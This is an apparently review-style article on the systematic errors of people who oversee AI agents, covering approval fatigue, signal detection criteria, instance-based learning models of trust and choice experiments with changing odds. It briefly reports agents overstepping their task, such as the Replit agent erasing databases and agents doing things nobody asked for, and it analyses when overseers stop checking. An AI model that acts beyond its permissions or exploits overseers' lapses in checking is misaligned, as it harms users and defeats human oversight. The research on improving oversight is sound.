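# Systematic errors of people who oversee autonomous AI agents

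## What overseers do and what counts as a systematic error

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment service, with limited human input. An agent's mistakes can delete files, spend money or publish private data before anyone reads its output, so developers and legislators want people to watch over agents as they work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An overseer is the person responsible for noticing and stopping an agent's unwanted actions. Some overseers are trained auditors, while others are ordinary users, because agents ask their users for permission as they work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this blurs the line between user and overseer.

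Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They count oversight as effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe. Oversight depends on people's judgement, which goes wrong in fairly predictable ways. For example, overseers can misjudge an agent after a month without problems, after a bad first day with a new tool, or because failures are rare.

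### Three oversight jobs

The most familiar job is approving single actions. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent shows a prompt before running a command that would delete a folder. The developer clicks yes or no within seconds, based on one line of text. Users who see many such prompts tend to stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

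An overseer may instead watch a run and interrupt it. For example, someone lets an agent book a trip and follows on screen as it moves through an airline's website, ready to press stop if it picks a non-refundable fare. The overseer sees the whole sequence, but at the agent's pace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers and found that these developers rarely watched runs this way. When they did, they skimmed the logs or took an unusually long run time as a hint that something was wrong.

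Auditing means reviewing the record of an agent's work after the agent has finished. For example, a bookkeeper goes through the log of invoices that an agent paid last month, looking for any that it should have queried. The auditor can take as long as the budget allows, but the money has already left the account. The developers in Dhanorkar's study talked about auditing more than any other oversight job, and their standards varied with the stakes. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo.

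Engineers and lawyers divide oversight in much the same way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for governing agents that act in the physical world, has separate modes for approval before execution, interruption at any time and inspection afterwards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes retrospective from real-time oversight under Article 14 and adds continuous monitoring of the system as a whole. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, so approval has to be limited to chosen checkpoints, with monitoring and batch review covering the rest.

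What overseers can see differs from job to job, and this matters when assigning blame. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in one low-level command. That user has made no error of judgement. Gaube and colleagues say that successful monitoring requires the relevant cue to be available and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. Psychological biases affect noticing and interpretation, so debiasing cannot help an overseer who was never shown the cue.

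### How an agent's behaviour changes

Overseers learn about an agent by working with it, and what they learn can go out of date. For example, a supplier may replace the underlying model overnight, and the overseer may not hear of it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used an agent that another team had set up, thought that team had probably chosen the model too, and saw only "the end-user impact".

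Other changes happen gradually over a long task. A second developer reported that after 30 minutes or an hour, with a lot of accumulated context, an agent "starts doing random things", including things nobody had asked for. Another described an agent that settled an important technical question in one part of a project and, hours later, settled it differently in another part. Neither developer could identify a single step at which the agent became unreliable.

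In rare episodes, an agent that has behaved well many times does something destructive. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the Replit coding agent's erasure of databases. The agent need not have changed before such an episode, because the failure was always possible and the overseer had not yet seen it.

How an overseer should learn from experience depends on which of these they face. After a model update, they should give most weight to the past few days, because last year's record is a poor guide. When failures are rare, only a long record is informative. If an agent does something destructive in one run out of 200, twenty runs in a row will all be clean about 90% of the time, so twenty clean runs are almost no evidence that the agent is safe. Overseers seldom know which situation they are in, and a habit that works well in one will mislead them in the other.

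### Random and systematic error

A systematic error leans in a predictable direction and does not average out over many judgements. Suppose an agent makes a mistake 2% of the time, and ten overseers estimate that rate. If their estimates scatter between 1% and 3%, the errors are random and the average will be close to the truth. But if all ten have seen few mistakes in the past week and estimate about 0.5%, their average will be about 0.5% too. Adding more people with the same recent experience will not remove this error, and their agreement may make the wrong figure look well founded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when AI agents carry out safety research, undetected systematic errors in individual results or flawed ways of combining correlated evidence could lead people to deploy an unsafe system, believing they had checked it.

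Calling a judgement an error requires a standard. Often the standard is clear, such as whether an invoice was a duplicate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) shows that it is less clear when overseers look for unfair outputs, because someone must first choose a definition of fairness. A different definition would make some correct flags false. The same problem arises with agents whenever "unwanted" depends on what the user would have wanted.

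A standard for how much an overseer should check is also needed, and it should weigh the time checking takes against the time missed errors waste. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer checking a draft with nine financial figures. Looking up each figure takes 3 minutes, so checking all nine takes 27, while a missed error wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every figure therefore saves time on average when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. Skipping the checks is sensible at an error rate of 1% but not at 10%.

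Complacency here means checking a system less than its risk of failure warrants. Inferring it from a missed failure alone would be circular, because a person who checks exactly as often as they should will still miss some. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* avoids this circularity by calculating the best checking pattern for a flight simulation with one automated task, then calculating the losses from participants' actual checking. People working with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that led to greater losses. This approach requires a full account of potential losses and failure rates, which is available in a simulation but usually not in an office.

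Several of the errors in question concern the weight that people give to different parts of their experience:

- A recency effect gives recent experiences more weight than older ones. An overseer who has just seen an email agent misaddress a message rejects the next ten drafts, all of them fine.
- A primacy effect gives the first experiences lasting weight. An agent that failed on its first day remains "the unreliable one" after months of good work.
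- A frequency effect is a shift in judgement caused by how often a person has met a kind of event. Someone who has approved 500 harmless deletions comes to see deletions as harmless.

Whether any of these is an error depends on the standard. After a model update, for example, weighting recent cases heavily is close to what a statistician would advise. Instance-based learning, a theory of how people judge a situation by recalling similar past cases, predicts when such weightings will arise and how strong they will be.

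Researchers also need to distinguish what people say about a system from what they do with it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the person uses the system or acts on its output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. By the same reasoning, a hurried clerk may accept the output of a tool they distrust. So a questionnaire showing that overseers trust an agent less is weak evidence that they check it more.

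Lee and See also measure trust against a standard, the system's true capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds this capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Resolution is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust, which is a serious problem when the system is an agent that is repeatedly updated.

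### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory describes an overseer's performance more exactly, and both Langer and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues recommend it for oversight. An overseer can flag a faulty action (a hit) or let it through (a miss), and can flag a sound action (a false alarm) or correctly let it through. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains that the theory assumes that each case produces evidence of some strength in the person's mind, that this strength overlaps between cases with a signal (here, a faulty action) and cases without one, and that the person reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

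Two numbers then describe the person. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well they tell faulty from sound actions. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence they require before flagging one. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people who sorted images of blood cells, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

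Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher c means the person flags less.

If an agent performs 1,000 actions and 10 are faulty, the base rate, or share of actions that are faulty, is 1%. One overseer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Another demands more evidence and has a hit rate of 56% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both have a sensitivity of about 2.5. They differ only in their criteria, which are 0.4 for the first and 1.1 for the second.

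| Overseer | Faults caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower criterion | 8 | about 50 | 95% |
| Higher criterion | 5 or 6 | about 10 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99% |

The last row shows why accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. A person who never looks at the screen is right 99% of the time, more often than the overseer who catches eight faults out of ten.

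The low base rate also makes most flags false alarms. With the lower criterion, only 8 of about 58 flags, or one in seven, point to a real fault. Automated detectors have the same problem. In one set of tests in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), at least 97% of a detector's flags were correct, but 87% of the agent runs in those tests had failed. According to the paper, most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates. Overseers who learn from experience that flags are usually wrong are correct, but they may still draw a dangerous conclusion from this.

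A change in an overseer's criterion can look like a change in ability. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI models acting as overseers, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence about people. Five models judged sound and faulty recommendations, which came with more or less detailed accounts of how an assistant had checked its work. The models caught at least 99% of the faults regardless of the level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from wrongly flagging 58% of the sound recommendations to wrongly flagging 96%. Its lower accuracy score would have looked like a loss of ability, although the model had actually become more suspicious.

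The numbers so far don't show which of the two human overseers in the example is making a mistake. The lower criterion catches two or three more faults but raises about 40 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed fault is more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. In the theory's standard form, the best criterion depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an overseer with a sensitivity of 2.5 does best with a criterion near 1.9, catching only about 3 of the 10 faults and raising one false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best criterion is close to zero, and the overseer catches 9 faults and raises over 100 false alarms. A high miss rate on rare faults therefore doesn't prove bias. The systematic error is the distance between the criterion a person uses and the best one given the stakes. When a missed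 fault means a wiped database, a criterion set to minimise the number of mistakes is far too high.

### Why the question matters now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, includes these errors in its research agenda. In *Cognitive Science*, the part of the agenda on human supervision, AISI expects automated filters to screen agents' work first, with people confirming any costly action that follows. It warns that, by default, an auditor would see a stream of data that is "nearly all fine", which makes it hard to stay alert for rare failures. AISI lists this imbalance as a source of cognitive bias that researchers should measure and reduce, and calls for trials of auditing methods with human participants. It adds that auditors will often be reading unfamiliar code.

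Auditing is one of several places where human error can enter. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the same institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgements shape AI systems at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing agents, and that researchers have studied the psychology of those judgements remarkably little. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's own expertise. Recency, primacy and frequency effects belong under biased judgement, and the monotony of auditing belongs under limited attention.

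AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, had reached £27 million in total funding and chosen its first 60 grantees, with cognitive science among the fields covered. Psychologists have studied distortions of judgement for decades. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and three co-authors, says that known distortions "contaminate" the human feedback that developers use to train AI systems, and that researchers have rarely applied the literature on them to the open-ended text that raters evaluate.

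## How instance-based learning predicts an overseer's judgement

Instance-based learning (IBL), the theory that people judge by recalling similar cases, applies when they have experience to go on but no stated odds. Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere proposed it in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making* (2003) to explain how people learn to control changing systems. They tested it on a simulated water purification plant, where an operator allocates resources as conditions shift. Gonzalez writes in *The Boundaries of Instance-Based Learning Theory for Explaining Decisions from Experience* that a computer model built on the theory closely matched how people learned the task.

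The theory's memory equations come from ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a cognitive architecture, which is a computer program that simulates human memory, perception and action under realistic limits. Psychologists derived the equations from experiments, and IBL applies them to decisions. IBL has no separate component for trust or bias, so any trust or bias in its predictions must come from ordinary remembering and forgetting.

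The theory has a good record on simple repeated choices. A simplified version was entered in the Technion Prediction Tournament, a contest in which researchers fitted their models to 60 choice problems and then predicted what people would do in 60 new ones. It did not win, but according to Gonzalez, later versions predicted the same choices better than the winners had. Gonzalez and Dutt (2011) presented one of these versions, and Lejarraga, Dutt and Gonzalez presented another in *Instance-based Learning*, where a single model covers three kinds of choice task.

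### The calculation

A person stores each experience as a case with three parts: the situation, the action they took and the outcome. For example, a coding agent asks to delete a folder (situation), the developer accepts without checking (action), and nobody misses the folder (outcome). When a similar request comes up, some stored cases come to mind more easily than others. ACT-R expresses this ease as a number called activation:

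A = ln[ Σ (t − tₚ)^(−d) ] + noise

Here t is the present moment and each tₚ is a time when the person met the case, so t − tₚ is the age of that encounter. Every encounter adds a term to the sum, which makes frequent cases more active. The terms shrink with age at a rate set by the decay parameter, d. If d is 0, old and new encounters count equally. If d is 0.5, the usual default in ACT-R, an encounter four steps back counts half as much as one from the previous step, and if d is 1 it counts a quarter as much. The noise is a random amount that changes each time, so a person with the same memories will not always decide the same way.

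The next step turns activations into probabilities of recall:

Pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(Aⱼ/τ)

The number τ is the retrieval temperature. When it is low, the most active case crowds out the others, and when it is high, recall is spread more evenly. The last step multiplies each remembered outcome u by its probability of recall and adds up the results:

V = Σ Pᵢ × uᵢ

This sum is the option's blended value. The person works it out for each option and chooses the option with the higher value. Gonzalez sometimes adds an inertia rule, under which the person repeats the last choice with some fixed probability. This rule seems to describe someone clicking "approve" out of habit fairly well.

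A new overseer has no cases to recall. Gonzalez (2023), in *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents*, explains that IBL models then use a rule of thumb or a few invented cases that represent the person's expectations. An overseer's expectations might come from a supplier's demonstration or a colleague's warning.

### An agent that fails in 4 of 20 actions

Suppose an overseer has seen the outcomes of 20 actions, 4 of them failures, and must decide about the next one. If we ignore noise and set the temperature to 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and each past action has a weight proportional to its age raised to the power −d. The latest action has an age of 1 and the oldest an age of 20.

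With d = 0.5, the 20 weights add up to 7.60. If the failures came last, their weights (1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50) add up to 2.78, so the remembered failure rate is 2.78/7.60, or 37%. If the failures came first, their weights add up to 0.93, and the remembered rate is 12%.

| Decay parameter d | Remembered failure rate, failures last | Remembered failure rate, failures first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
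| 0.5 | 37% | 12% |
| 1 | 58% | 6% |

Suppose accepting an action without checking it is worth +1 if the action is sound and −5 if it is faulty, and checking is worth 0. Accepting is then worthwhile only if the failure rate is below one in six (16.7%). Both overseers have seen 4 failures in 20 actions and forget at the same rate (d = 0.5), but the one who saw early failures values accepting at +0.26 and accepts, while the one who saw late failures values it at −1.2 and checks.

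If the agent has not changed, the best estimate of its failure rate is 20%. Accepting is then worth −0.2, and both overseers should check. The one who saw early failures makes a mistake by accepting, while the other is right to check but greatly overestimates the danger. Both overseers are right if the agent has changed, for example because the supplier repaired it after the fourth action or broke it with an update after the sixteenth. An overseer who remembered all 20 actions and weighted them equally would keep checking a repaired agent unnecessarily.

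The example is extreme, because the order of the failures is itself evidence that the agent has changed. If an agent fails at a steady rate and 4 of its 20 actions fail, the chance that those are the first 4 is 1 in 4,845. In IBL, cases fade at the same rate whether or not the pattern suggests a change, so the theory predicts a recency effect even when failures are scattered at random.

The same equations produce a frequency effect. Suppose an overseer has seen 100 sound actions when an update makes the agent fail every time. With d = 0.5, the overseer needs to see five failures before checking looks better than accepting. After 1,000 sound actions, they need to see 36. A long good record therefore slows the response to a change, though much less than it would without forgetting. After 100 sound actions, the overseer would need to see 21 failures with d = 0, but only one with d = 1.

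### What makes two cases similar

An overseer who is about to approve a database command will think more of earlier database commands than of spelling corrections, but the model so far treats all past actions as equally relevant. *Applying Generative Artificial Intelligence to cognitive models of decision making* (Malloy and Gonzalez, 2024) gives the usual way to account for relevance. The modeller lists the features of a situation and scores how well each stored case matches the present one on each feature, from 0 to 1. Every mismatch lowers the case's activation. With the standard settings, and the temperature still at 1, a case that does not match at all on one feature counts 37% as much as it would if that feature matched fully.

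Whether an overseer attends to the type of command can change the decision. Suppose the 4 failures were all database commands, the 16 sound actions were all text edits, and d is 0, so that order has no effect. An overseer who attends to the type of command remembers a failure rate of 40% when the agent proposes a database command and 8% when it proposes a text edit, and so checks the database command and accepts the text edit. An overseer who ignores the type remembers a rate of 20% for both and checks both.

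Gonzalez cites classic studies in which experts based their decisions on a few well-chosen features, while novices compared situations more thoroughly. An engineer and a newcomer could therefore read the same log and form different expectations of the agent.

### When nobody checks

The overseers in these examples saw the outcome of every action, but real overseers often see an outcome only if they check. Suppose an overseer checks an agent's first 20 actions, finds them all sound, and accepts everything from then on without checking. An update then makes the agent fail half the time. Because the overseer's trust has ended the checks that would reveal these failures, none of them enters the overseer's memory. Every stored outcome is still +1, so the value of accepting remains +1 whatever the value of d.

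A lucky run of sound actions can lead an overseer to stop checking. The overseer who saw four late failures checks at first, but with d = 0.5, six sound actions in a row bring the remembered failure rate below one in six, and the overseer stops. An agent with a steady failure rate of 20% has about a one in four chance of getting its next six actions right. Too much suspicion is easier to correct, because an overseer who checks every action sees every outcome.

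Under the theory, an overseer who has stopped checking may start again. The overseer who saw four early failures now remembers a failure rate of 12% and accepts actions without looking. As all 20 remembered cases get older, the differences between their ages matter less, and the early failures regain some of their weight. After 12 unseen actions, the remembered rate passes 16.7% and the overseer starts checking again. This can't happen to an overseer who has no failures in memory.

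It also assumes that people store nothing when they see no outcome, but they may instead treat the absence of complaints as a success. If the same overseer remembers the next 20 unexamined actions as successes, the remembered failure rate drops to 6%, regardless of what the agent did. IBL does not specify which of these happens. Gonzalez names feedback as one of the two least developed parts of the theory, along with the recognition of similar cases. Delayed feedback adds a further difficulty. If a customer reports a wrong payment three weeks later, the overseer has to work out which approval led to it.

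Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, distinguish systems whose performance is always visible from those that people can judge only by using them. Air traffic controllers can see how their radar is working even when they disregard it. But people who sort photocopies by hand learn nothing about the copier's automatic sorter, so they may still distrust the sorter after it has been repaired.

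Overseers of AI agents can persist in trusting an agent too much or too little, depending on what they do when they don't accept an action. If they check the action, they learn whether it was sound, and excessive trust is the error that lasts. If they reject it unread and do the work themselves, they learn nothing about the agent, and excessive distrust lasts instead.

Gao and Lee's model and IBL also make different predictions about overseers who see no outcomes. In Gao and Lee's model, belief moves towards the system's true capability while information is available, and drifts back towards the person's initial belief when it is not. In IBL, belief drifts towards a plain count of the stored cases. If an overseer began with high hopes and then saw many failures, Gao and Lee's model predicts that the high hopes would return after a period without feedback, while IBL predicts that the failures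 would still count. An experiment that withheld outcomes for a while could distinguish the two models.

### A simulated operator

The most detailed application of IBL to automation is a model of a visual search task. *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues) presents a first version of the model, and *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) uses it to simulate faults and attacks.

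In the task, a person looks for a target in aerial images from a drone. Before each search, they choose one of two helpers, each of which shows an arrow meant to point to the target. The "Commander" is always right, but its arrow takes five seconds to appear. The automated assistant responds at once but is right only 70% of the time, and its arrow points to a random place on the other trials. The screen shows the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors that supplied them, or both. The assistant fails if the data are more than 24 hours old or come from a single sensor, so a person who sees both cues can learn exactly when to avoid it. Sixteen people each did 572 trials, divided equally among four displays: age only, sensors only, both as text, and both as a graphic.

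The simulated operator stores the cues, its choice, whether the arrow was right and how long the search took. On each trial it chooses the helper with the shorter expected search time, then follows the arrow if it predicts that the arrow is right. The researchers gave it three starting cases to represent what a person might learn from the instructions and a little practice. They left every memory parameter at its ACT-R default, including d = 0.5, and ran 20 simulations for each display.

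The simulation matched people fairly well. The assistant was about as likely to be right when people chose it as when the simulated operator did. People and the simulation differed most with a single cue, where people were better at reserving the Commander for trials on which the assistant would fail. Blaha and colleagues suggest that people used what they had learned from one display on the next, whereas the simulated operator started each display from scratch.

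People and the simulated operator also both overestimated the assistant's reliability, which was 70%. People's average ratings ranged from 74% to 82%, depending on the display, and the simulated operator's estimates ranged from 77% to 81%. A likely reason is that operators tended to choose the assistant when the cues were good, and did not see where its arrow would have pointed when they chose the Commander. In the simulation, the assistant was right on 77% to 82% of the trials on which the operator chose it, close to the operator's estimates. An overseer who gives an agent only its easiest jobs could overrate it in the same way.

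This is encouraging evidence for the theory, but it is not a prediction, because the researchers chose the features, the starting cases and the decision rule for data they already had. They did not fit any memory parameters. The study had only 16 participants. Its task also differs from oversight in an important way because the Commander is never wrong, while a person who checks an agent's code may still miss the bug.

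Lebiere and colleagues then asked what would happen if the assistant's reliability changed, for example because of a cyberattack. They made it fail on 10% of the trials on which it would have been right, lowering its overall reliability from 70% to about 63%. In other runs, they put the same number of extra failures into the first third of the trials. They also tried making the assistant more reliable at the start, and making the Commander less so. No people took part in these tests. The table gives the share of trials on which the simulated operator chose the Commander.

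| Change to the task | Age cue only | Sensor cue only | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Extra failures spread over all trials | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Same number of failures, all in the first third | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| Assistant more reliable in the first third | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| Commander less reliable in the first third | 10% | 15% | 10% |

Early failures reduced the operator's use of the assistant more than the same number of failures spread throughout. Failures concentrated in the middle third had about the same effect as scattered ones, so timing mattered more than concentration. The model produces this primacy effect even though old cases fade from its memory. Lebiere and colleagues attribute the effect to the lack of established trust at the start.

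Selective experience could explain why the effect lasts. After a bad start, the operator uses the assistant less and so sees fewer of the successes that would offset the early failures. *Instance-Based Decision Making Model of Repeated Binary Choice*, by Lebiere, Gonzalez and Martin, applied IBL to ordinary repeated choices, and Lebiere and colleagues cite it for the idea that biased sampling can make people avoid risk. Early failures may also have affected the totals more simply because more trials followed them. The results for the operator's beliefs are less clear than those for its choices. The article's text describes a significant fall in estimated reliability after early failures, but its table lists estimates of 81% to 83%, no lower than without the failures.

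The last two rows of the table show the opposite danger. When the assistant did unusually well at first, the operator turned to the Commander less often, and the decrease was mostly on trials where the assistant was going to fail. Trouble with the Commander had a stronger effect. This suggests that overseers of AI agents may come to rely too much on an agent if checking is slow or frustrating in the first weeks, even if the agent is no better than before.

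### Extending the theory to text and images

Drone operators had two numbers to consider, but overseers of AI agents read plans, emails and code changes, which don't come with a short list of features. Researchers have therefore begun to measure similarity with neural networks, which convert a text or an image into a long list of numbers so that similar items have similar lists. Malloy and Gonzalez tested several ways of combining IBL with generative AI in three experiments on learning from images or text. The best version used a generative model both to form the memories and to predict people's actions. Other researchers have used language models in IBL models of how people judge phishing emails.

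Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026), in *AIBL*, apply the approach to machine learning tasks such as classifying text. Replacing hand-chosen features with learned ones raised accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points on the tasks where they compared the two. They also point out that when nothing in memory resembles the present situation, ordinary IBL still uses the nearest cases and treats weak evidence as strong. Their system keeps unfamiliar cases in a separate store until similar ones recur.

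This design is sensible for a machine, but it may not describe people. An overseer who sees an agent do something entirely new may well compare it with the closest familiar action and approve it on that basis. Finding out whether people do this, and how often, requires experiments with people, because higher accuracy on a classification task doesn't show how people judge.

### Free parameters and missing tests

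The predictions depend heavily on numbers the modeller chooses. Malloy and Gonzalez give the usual defaults as 0.5 for decay and 0.25 for noise. Malloy, Rajput and colleagues (2026) give them as 0.25 for decay and 0.5 for noise in *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory*, which uses IBL to decide how much computing effort an AI model should spend on a question. With a decay of 0.25, the two overseers in the 20-action example would remember failure rates of 27% and 16%, much closer together than 37% and 12%. Gonzalez's chapter on the theory's boundaries uses a decay of 5, at which an action two steps back counts only 1/32 as much as the latest one.

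The predictions also depend on how the model stores repeated outcomes and on its temperature. In Gonzalez's version, identical outcomes share a single stored case that grows more active with each repetition. At a temperature of 1, this gives the same result as storing each outcome separately. But IBL models usually set the temperature at the noise parameter times √2, or about 0.35 with the usual default, which gives the more common outcome extra weight. With no forgetting, an overseer who has seen 4 failures in 20 actions then remembers a failure rate of 2%, compared with 20% if the model stores all 20 actions separately. The lower figure could help explain why people who learn from experience often act as if rare events were even rarer than they are. With d = 0.5 and the failures last, the remembered rate is 18% with shared storage and 74% with separate storage.

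A researcher who can adjust all of this after seeing the data can fit many patterns of behaviour. Better tests fit the parameters to one set of choices and then predict another, as the Technion tournament required. Even that may not be enough. Gonzalez argues that researchers should compare the model with individual people, both in the steps they go through and in their final choices.

The modeller has just as much freedom in defining similarity. In the database example, adding one feature reversed a decision, and nobody knows in advance which features a given overseer attends to. Gonzalez says that researchers still need to establish how people weigh features, how those weights change over time and whether the usual formulas for similarity are psychologically accurate. Learned similarity uses features from a neural network instead of a list chosen by the modeller, but those features may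 not match what an overseer notices.

The theory also gets some behaviour wrong. In one experiment that Gonzalez describes, 20 people chose repeatedly between a certain 11 points and an even chance of 21 points or 1 point, which are worth the same on average. People began by choosing the two options about equally often and then moved away from the risky one. But the IBL model avoided the risky option at first and then moved towards choosing the two equally often. Gonzalez suggests that people kept fearing the 1-point outcome, and that the model leaves out this kind of reasoning. If so, IBL may underestimate how long an overseer will avoid an agent that once did something alarming. The theory also leaves out most emotional and social influences, such as pressure from a manager to clear the queue by a deadline.

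Nobody seems to have tested IBL on people who oversee modern AI agents. Dong, Fang and colleagues applied it to dispatchers working with automated decision support in *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-automation Teaming*, a second case from conventional automation. The closest recent work is *CoAX* (2026), which builds on IBL to model how people interpret explanations of an AI system's output. The people it models compare the present case with remembered examples, as an overseer might, but they don't decide whether to let an agent act. A direct test would need a record of which outcomes each overseer saw and when, because the theory's predictions about trust depend more on that history than on the agent's true failure rate.

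## Choice experiments in which the odds change

Psychologists already have such records for a much simpler task. In a typical experiment, a person chooses between two unlabelled buttons about a hundred times and wins or loses points with each press, while the odds change without notice. The computer logs every outcome the person sees. The task involves no AI agent, but the person, like an overseer, must decide how far to trust past outcomes when the odds may have changed.

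### Options that improve and options that worsen

Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, tested 525 people online. Participants chose between a safe button that always paid 250 points and a risky button that paid either 500 points or nothing. For some participants, the risky button's chance of paying started at 1% and rose by one percentage point per trial until it reached 100%. For others it started at 100% and fell at the same rate, and for the rest it stayed at 50%. Both buttons paid about the same on average over the whole session, but in the two changing conditions the better choice switched from one button to the other at the midpoint. Some people saw only the outcome of the button they pressed (partial feedback), while others also saw what the other button would have paid (full feedback).

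The table gives the share of choices after the midpoint that went to the button that was now better.

| Change in the risky button | Better button after the midpoint | Full feedback | Partial feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening | Safe | 64% | 67% |
| Improving | Risky | 52% | 44% |

People were much slower to take up a risk that had become worthwhile than to drop one that no longer was. When the risky button's odds were improving, they began choosing it more than half the time only after trial 75, when it was already paying out three times in four.

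Missing information explains part of this. People with partial feedback who had stopped pressing the risky button could not see it getting better, a problem psychologists call the hot-stove effect. With full feedback, people could see the risky button pay out on trial after trial, but the gap between the two conditions only narrowed from 23 points to 12.

A failure to notice the change doesn't explain the rest either. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants who reported a change placed it fairly accurately, at around trial 40 with full feedback and trial 60 with partial feedback. But those who noticed an improvement chose the better button less often than those who noticed a decline.

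A dislike of risk is the most likely remaining cause. Konstantinidis and his co-authors reanalysed an earlier experiment in which both buttons were risky but the design was otherwise the same, and found no reliable difference between improving and worsening options. People seem to need more evidence to give up a sure 250 points than to go back to it. For an overseer, checking is the sure option. If the result carries over, overseers will be slower to stop checking an agent that has improved than to start checking one that has got worse, which wastes time but is fairly safe.

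### Who adapts

The researchers also fitted an instance-based learning model and a simpler model, the delta rule, to each participant's choices. A higher decay parameter d in the first model, or a higher learning rate φ in the second, means stronger recency. The table gives the medians.

| Risky button | d, partial feedback | d, full feedback | φ, partial feedback | φ, full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
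| Steady | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Improving | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Worsening | 1.39 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

With a decay of 0.26, an outcome from four trials ago counts about 70% as much as the latest one, but with a decay of 1.39, only about 15% as much.

Konstantinidis and colleagues then divided participants by how often they chose the better button in the last 30 trials. Those who had adapted well had higher decay values than the others, regardless of which way the odds had moved or what kind of feedback they received. The same was true when both buttons were risky. A strong recency effect was associated with better choices when the odds changed, though it would be a handicap with an option whose odds stayed the same.

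This evidence is partly circular. The researchers estimated each person's decay from the same choices that showed whether the person had adapted, and the model will tend to fit late switchers with low decay, meaning a long memory, whatever the real reason for the delay. To address this, they used the values fitted in one condition to simulate choices in the other. Simulated people with high decay adapted better in both directions. These simulations show what the model implies, but no real participant took part in both conditions.

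Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that recency is an individual trait, but their medians fit this poorly. Because they assigned people to conditions at random, a fixed trait should have had roughly the same median in every condition, yet the medians for decay range from 0.24 to 1.39. People may forget faster when they sense that things are changing, or the parameter may also reflect other influences, such as a dislike of risk. *Learning Myopia*, by Jones and Sieck, supports the idea that people adjust how much they rely on recent outcomes. Participants sorted items into categories in a task where each outcome was related to the one before, and their reliance on recent outcomes adapted to the structure of the task. If overseers adjust in the same way, those who have been through several model updates should give old cases less weight than those whose agent has never changed. An instance-based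 model with a fixed decay does not predict this difference.

### The delta rule and the cost of learning fast

Under the delta rule, a person keeps a single running estimate for each option and corrects it after every outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + φ × (outcome − old estimate)

Suppose an overseer estimates an agent's failure rate at 10% and then sees the agent fail, which counts as an outcome of 1. The estimate rises to 37% with a learning rate of 0.30, but only to about 12% with a learning rate of 0.02.

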